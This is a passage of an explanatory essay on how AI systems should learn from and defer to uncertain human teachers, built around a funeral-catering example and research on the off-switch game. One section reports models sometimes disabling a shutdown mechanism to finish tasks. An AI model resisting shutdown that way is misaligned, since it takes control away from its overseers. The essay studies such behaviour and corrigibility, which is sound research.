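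| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, though only narrowly for the car with 30% random moves. For the car with 10% random moves, annotators did better by assuming it made none. For the least reliable car, assuming 10% random moves led to a lower return than assuming none, even though 10% was closer to the truth.

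To test whether beliefs affect real people's preferences, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants. Some first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. The researchers analysed 46 people per group after quality checks and the random removal of a few people to equalise the groups.

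People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Participants who had seen the crash also wrote more negative comments about the car's skills, which suggests the video had changed their view of the car. It may also have made them warier of driving in general. The researchers didn't train a car on these answers, so the study doesn't show how much the difference would matter in practice.

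One recommendation is to tell annotators about the system's known limitations, or to show them its current behaviour between rounds of feedback. The examples of behaviour have to be representative, because a developer who hid failures could steer annotators towards riskier choices.

A teacher's beliefs about a system can also make her old feedback misleading. Suppose Ruth chose sandwiches for a party last year because she doubted that the assistant could organise a hot meal. If the assistant concluded that she preferred sandwiches, it may still serve them at the funeral, although it could now manage the stew she would have preferred.

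### Values nobody has had to weigh

The methods above help with different things that Ruth might not know:

| Method | Facts about the setting | What the system can do | Values she has never weighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Avoids features that training left undetermined | No help | Treats them as unknown weights |
| A separate rule for each setting | Covers settings she thinks of | No help | May prompt her to weigh them |
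| Teaching across environments | Covers features that vary in the listed settings | No help | Assumes she already has |
| Showing annotators the system's behaviour | No help | Corrects mistaken beliefs | No help |

The smoked eel belongs in the last column. An assistant using inverse reward design would treat the reward weight for eel as uncertain and keep it off the menu, as it did with shellfish. Leaving out shellfish makes sense if Ruth has a view on it that she forgot to include in her rule. But she has never had to decide how much her father's tastes should count against his guests', so there may be no weight for the assistant to be uncertain about, and leaving out the eel would then make that decision for her.

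Leaving the question out of the objective would be worse. Hadfield-Menell shows in a thesis that, under general conditions, optimising a fixed but incomplete account of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses, because what the account includes competes for resources with what it omits. If Ruth asks only for tasty, cheap food, the assistant will drop the eel to save a dollar. A more capable assistant would find more such savings. The thesis proposes two theoretical solutions, revising the objective as the system works and limiting how much the system changes the world.

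Ruth could also plan the funeral with her father while he is alive. They could visit the hall, count the chairs and find out whether he wants eel. She might also decide how much his wishes should count. But she would only be imagining the funeral when she decided, and she might feel differently in the week it takes place.

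## How should a system ask and defer when its teacher is unsure?

In the week of the funeral, the assistant can act on its best guess about the food or check with Ruth first. She is busy, upset and unsure what she wants, so her answer may be no better than the assistant's guess. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine trying to serve a person gains by leaving the decision to that person.

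### When asking pays

In the game, a robot is considering an action that would give a human a reward U, which the robot doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (for a reward of 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both try to maximize the human's reward.

Suppose the assistant is thinking of ordering a hot buffet. It believes there is a 60% chance that this is worth +1 to Ruth and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Ordering without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If it asks, and she judges rightly with probability r, a good buffet goes ahead with probability r and a bad one with probability 1 − r. Asking is therefore worth

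0.6r − 0.4(1 − r) = r − 0.4.

If Ruth is always right, asking is worth 0.6, compared with 0.2 for acting without asking. If she is right 60% of the time, the two options are worth the same. If she is only guessing, asking is worth 0.1, so the assistant does better to act without asking.

The same calculation works for other starting beliefs. If the gain from a good buffet equals the loss from a bad one, the assistant should ask Ruth only if she is right more often than its own best guess. For example, an assistant that is 95% sure should consult only someone who is right more than 95% of the time.

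Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the human to decide is never worse if the human is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its proposed action could have either positive or negative value for the human. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to wait for someone who might make a mistake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

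For people who make mistakes, they use a version of the Boltzmann model. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those interventions were unrelated to U, like a lightning strike that cuts the power. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's decision depends more strongly on U.

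A designer could make the robot wait more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the robot would make poor use of what it knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty is accurate, and that exaggeration reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

If Ruth has no idea whether a hot buffet would be good, her decision hardly depends on U, so the assistant has little reason to ask her. That may be acceptable for the buffet, because she can find out at the lunch whether it was a good idea, but it seems wrong for the smoked eel. If she has never weighed her father's tastes against his guests', there may be no right answer for her to give, in which case r has no meaning. Most people would still think the decision was hers. The game can't represent this, because in it the assistant asks only to get a better outcome.

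### Reasons not to ask

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain system might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The second reason applies to anyone who is still finding out what they prefer. For example, if Ruth has never eaten Ethiopian food, asking her whether she would like it reveals only her guess.

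The human and the machine may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that this can give the machine new reasons to bypass the human. Suppose the assistant knows that the oven in the church hall is broken, and proposes cold food. Ruth thinks the oven works, so she would reasonably reject a good plan. Here the assistant could tell her about the oven. But in general, letting the machine tell the human more doesn't always make it more willing to defer, and giving the human more information can make it less willing.

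Asking takes time and attention too. If each question reduces the value Ruth gets in the buffet example by 0.1, she has to be right more than 70% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. If it reduces that value by 0.4 or more, the assistant gains nothing by asking even if she is always right. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, include such reductions in a version where the human first sends the robot a set of choices. The robot fits a reward function to them, then decides whether to act, do nothing or ask. If sending messages reduces the value at all, a robot that treats its estimate as certain will never ask, however good the human's judgement is.

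In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices made by a simulated human. It never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the reward function, but it did defer under each of three methods that tracked uncertainty, even though two of them were only approximate. This is a practical reason to add a measure of uncertainty to ordinary reward models, which usually produce a single score. However, the simulated humans all had a definite reward function, and the robot's uncertainty was about what that function was.

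### Options that a person cannot rank

The paper also lets the human answer that two options are too close to tell apart. If Ruth can't notice differences smaller than one point, she can say so instead of guessing. This barely changes the conclusions, because she still has a single scale, which she reads imprecisely.

A sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), replaces the single scale with several reward functions that can disagree. Two options are incomparable if each is better by a different function. Suppose eel is 3 points better than sandwiches as a tribute to Ruth's father and 2 points worse for the guests' comfort. If the assistant makes Ruth choose, she has to weigh the two, and she picks eel whenever she gives the tribute more than 40% of the weight. If that weight varies from day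 to day, with an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, she will pick eel about 69% of the time.

An assistant that assumes a single reward function will infer that eel is 0.8 points better and that Ruth gets it wrong 31% of the time. If it is 75% sure of its own plan, it will treat her as too unreliable to consult, although she has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a rational person who has to choose between incomparable options looks error-prone, and that a robot without uncertainty never defers to an error-prone person.

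The system could detect the misreading by looking at Ruth's easy choices. If a menu is better for both the tribute and the guests, she always chooses it, whatever weights she uses that day. She is inconsistent only when the two conflict, whereas a careless person would also make mistakes on the easy choices.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot should let people say that options are incomparable, and should learn several reward functions. No other action is then better than deferring to a rational person according to all of those functions. This doesn't show that deferring is best, because the robot may be unable to rank asking against acting. In their game, the human also keeps the existing option unless the new one is clearly better. That rule works for weekday dinners but not for the funeral, which has no existing menu.

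They call current training methods "flawed from the start" because annotators usually have to pick a winner. That seems too strong if Ruth's weights vary at random around 45%, since enough forced choices would reveal that average, which might be a fair summary of her view. But the criticism seems right if she favours eel whenever the assistant has just mentioned her father, because the average then depends on how often the assistant mentions him.

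### Incomparable, or equally good?

Suppose Ruth says she has no preference between eel and sandwiches. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a standard way to find out whether she considers them equally good or incomparable, the small-improvement test. The assistant offers slightly better eel, which she prefers to the original eel. If the original eel and the sandwiches were equally good, she should now choose the improved eel over the sandwiches. If she still has no preference, they were incomparable.

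Her inability to notice small differences could produce the same result. Suppose she does have a single scale, on which the eel is worth 5, the sandwiches 5.6 and the better eel 6.2, and she can't notice differences of less than 1. She prefers the better eel to the original, but can't choose between either of them and the sandwiches. The assistant should therefore try larger improvements as well. Any improvement of more than 2 points would make her choose the eel over the sandwiches, whereas a real conflict between her father and his guests might leave her unable to choose even after a much larger one.

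Wang argues that AI systems designed to find the best option can't recognise when options are incomparable. Many of them combine several objectives into a weighted sum, which always produces either a winner or a tie. Others list every option that nothing else beats on all counts. Eel and sandwiches would both be on that list whether Ruth found them incomparable or equally good. The list would also include a menu that made half the guests ill, if it were a dollar cheaper than the others.

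According to Wang, most philosophers who work on such choices think they can be hard even for someone who knows all the facts. A minority think there is always a right answer that the person can't see. The minority view would make r meaningful again for the assistant, but it wouldn't help Ruth find the answer.

### An instruction to stop

If deference depends on how well Ruth judges, the assistant may ignore her when she most wants it to stop. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models were warned, partway through a series of tasks, that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put instructions that take precedence.

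Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic order, in which the assistant first compares plans by whether they obey the instruction to stop, and considers the value of the menus only among plans that are equal on that point. A finite bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough, because enough unfinished work would outweigh it. If obeying is worth 15 and finishing a menu is worth 10, the assistant will stop when it has one menu left but carry on when it has two. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the assistant couldn't choose between them.

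They accept that strict priorities are harder to apply to vaguer rules. A car that put avoiding deaths above everything else could never drive, because every journey carries some risk. An instruction to shut down is much clearer, and it suits an unsure teacher because Ruth can tell the assistant to stop without knowing what she wants instead. How to build this ordering into a real system remains an open problem. The ordering also doesn't specify when or how the assistant should ask a question.

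### Letting people say they can't tell

A question can uncover a preference Ruth already has or lead her to form one. The simplest way to avoid creating preferences is to let her decline to answer.

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly loops by having an annotator compare pairs of simulated flights. If the annotator answered "I can't tell", the researchers replaced the pair. They showed 1,064 pairs to get 1,000 usable labels, so the annotator declined to judge about 6% of them. Of the 1,000 labels, 76 were ties. The drone learned to fly real loops from these labels. The annotator had also written a reward function for the same task, but agreed with it only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. The study had only one annotator and didn't test whether the "I can't tell" option improved the result.

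It also matters what the learner does with such an answer. If Ruth says she can't tell whether she prefers eel or sandwiches, the assistant could treat this in three ways:

| What the assistant records | What this implies | If sandwiches then become a dollar cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Her other answers have to decide | It depends on those answers |
| A tie | The two are equally good | It orders sandwiches |
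| That she can't rank them | Neither is better, and they may not be equal | It still has no winner, and can ask her |

Merk and colleagues recorded nothing when someone answered "I can't tell" and counted a tie as half a vote for each flight. If Ruth is torn rather than indifferent, recording a tie would be a mistake, because a trivial saving would then settle something she cares about.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". This doesn't show that the remaining answers are better, since some people may use the option to avoid thinking. A researcher could check by asking people who choose it to guess anyway, then repeating the question a month later with the choices in the opposite order. If their two guesses match about half the time, there was probably no preference to find. If they match much more often, the option was hiding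 weak preferences that the learner could have used. The option also doesn't identify people who don't notice they have no view.

### Asking again in different words

A system can identify some of those people by repeating questions, especially if it changes the wording. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to requests that differed only slightly in wording.

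The researchers think some inconsistent answers are still useful. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, that may be a real but weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it. But someone who always follows the wording could produce the same 75%. Changing one thing at a time would help to tell these cases apart. If Ruth's answer about farms depends on whether the question mentions storms, the assistant has found a consideration she may want to weigh, whereas if it depends on which farm is at the top of the screen, the questionnaire is flawed.

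However, repeating a question can also create the consistency it is supposed to measure. Ruth may remember her first answer and stick to it, like the people whose first price for a noise influenced their later ones. To find out how often this happens, a researcher could randomly give people one of two wordings of the first question, then ask everyone the same questions afterwards. If people already had preferences, the two groups should give similar answers by the end, so a lasting difference would suggest that the first question helped create the preferences measured later.

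The assistant can ask Ruth a first question about vegetables only once, so it can't run this experiment on a single choice. It could vary the first wording across similar choices, such as where to buy eggs, cheese and bread, but it would learn more about how much wording sways her answers than about any one preference. It would also use up much of her patience.

### Asking somebody else

Ruth's sister may know what their father's friends like to eat. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that can choose which teacher to ask. In each round, the system either picks an option, whose reward it can't see, or pays one of several teachers to compare two items. Each teacher has a price and a reliability β, as in the Boltzmann model.

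In their simplest example, the system picks one option and gets an apple, worth 8, then picks another and gets a banana, worth 2. It doesn't know these values, so it gives up the third round to ask an expert, who says that apples are better. From then on it always picks apples. Compared with guessing every round, it loses 5 points on average in the round when it asks and gains 3 in each later round, so it is ahead after two more rounds.

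One answer from a better teacher can be worth several from a worse one. Suppose the assistant wants to know which of two dishes is better, and their values differ by 1 point. Ruth has a β of 1, so she is right 73% of the time, while her sister has a β of 3 and is right 95% of the time. One answer from her sister is as informative as Ruth choosing one dish three more times than the other. Ruth's mistakes partly cancel her correct answers, so reaching that lead takes six or seven questions on average.

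Freedman and colleagues found that a system that plans when and whom to ask does better than one that asks for a fixed period or doesn't choose its teacher. They tested this on recommending research papers and applied the method to evaluating COVID-19 vaccines with unreliable tests. In both cases, some sources are plausibly more accurate than others.

The method assumes that all teachers share one reward function and differ only in reliability and cost. It can therefore find a person who already knows the answer, but it can't distinguish expertise from different values. If Ruth's sister firmly wants a plain lunch, her consistent answers may make her look like a reliable teacher. Freedman and colleagues leave such disagreements to social choice theory, which studies how to combine different people's preferences.

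For everyday food, the assistant could test whether the sister knows Ruth's tastes. Ruth and her sister could each predict how much Ruth will enjoy some unfamiliar dishes, and Ruth could rate each dish after eating it. If her sister's predictions were closer, they would be evidence of preferences Ruth hadn't discovered yet. A test like this couldn't show how much their father's tastes should count at his funeral.

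### Interviews and time to think

A language model can also interview Ruth. It might ask what she wants people to remember about the lunch, then follow up on her answer. This could bring out considerations that a choice between two menus would miss, but she may not be able to answer. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in trials with simulated users, where concrete examples worked better than questions. But examples may also change what she wants, since seeing eel on a sample menu could be what makes her want it.

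A study could measure how much interviews shape people's preferences by giving everyone the same facts but randomly assigning them different examples. After the interview, people would write down what they wanted, and a month later they would choose from a new set of menus. If the interviews had uncovered existing preferences, the groups should make similar choices on average. If people still leaned towards the examples they had seen, the interviews had helped to create their preferences. The delay is needed because conversations with an AI system can change what people say they want immediately afterwards.

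The system could also give Ruth time to think before she answers. Wang argues that people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and can form a preference where they had none without learning new facts. The classic example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and looking after his mother. If he thinks it over and decides to stay, he may have created his preference, but that doesn't make the preference a measurement error.

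Researchers studying deliberation could therefore ask some people to decide at once and others to wait a day, then compare how long their decisions last and whether rewording the question changes them. More stable decisions after the wait would show that thinking had settled something, but not that the preference had been there all along. On Wang's view that needn't matter, but it would matter whether Ruth weighed the options herself. The assistant has good reason to accept her choice of eel if she made it after an evening thinking about her father, and less reason if it spent that evening showing her photographs of his fishing trips.

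The interviewer's aims also affect people's answers. The researchers who questioned students about their inconsistent bets pressed them to be consistent. In a calmer conversation, more students might have been content to leave their bets inconsistent.

Few choices deserve this much attention. Wang thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and Ruth would probably say the same about napkins. Other choices leave no time to ask. A self-driving car has to choose its path continually, so it can't consult anyone about how to balance safety against progress. Engineers set that balance in advance, usually by testing what works, and don't claim that the result is an ethical judgement.

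### Norms instead of preferences

If Ruth can't supply a preference for every decision, the assistant needs another guide. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those norms. On this view, AI systems should not be aligned to human preferences even when they can measure them.

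A good caterer, for example, asks about allergies, keeps to the budget and checks with the family before dropping a dish that matters to them. An assistant could follow these norms without knowing Ruth's reward function, and even if she doesn't have one. The norms also provide a reason for asking about the eel that the off-switch game doesn't provide. A caterer should leave that decision to the family, even if the family is unsure.

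Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this challenge but leave the philosophical question open. They still treat the person's preferences as the target, but allow them to be incomplete. One argument for doing so is that norms often refer back to preferences. A caterer's duty is partly to serve food that the family will like, so the assistant still has to find out what that is. Norms can require it to ask about eel, but the answer depends on her preferences.

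Choosing the norms is another difficulty. Caterers have developed theirs over a long time, but people have only just begun to work out what an AI assistant should do. If a developer surveys the public, some respondents will have no view until they see the question, and their answers may depend on its wording. Negotiation gives people more chance to think and hear objections, but it can also favour whoever argues best or sets the agenda. The advantage of norms is that people can debate them openly before the system acts, instead of leaving a reward model to infer them from thousands of separate choices.

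### Teaching by explanation

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Reasons can cover situations that a rule leaves out. If Ruth tells the assistant "no prawns", it may still order a sauce made from shrimp. If she explains that her aunt is allergic to shellfish, it can rule out the sauce, and it can serve prawns when her aunt isn't there. But a mistaken reason also affects more decisions than a mistaken example, as happened when Ruth's love of lentil stew led to steamed kale.

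Anthropic acknowledges that parts of Claude's constitution may prove wrong, and that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. It therefore wants Claude, during the current period of AI development, to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its own ethical judgement.

This differs from the off-switch game, where the robot defers because it is unsure what the human wants. A model with flawed values might be quite sure of them, and would then see no benefit in deferring. Anthropic means its instruction to apply in that case too. The instruction resembles the priority that Benavoli and colleagues give to shutdown, but it is a general priority that Claude has to interpret, not a strict mathematical ordering. Whether a model will follow the instruction when it is confident that the humans are wrong depends on how well the training works,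 which the constitution can't guarantee.
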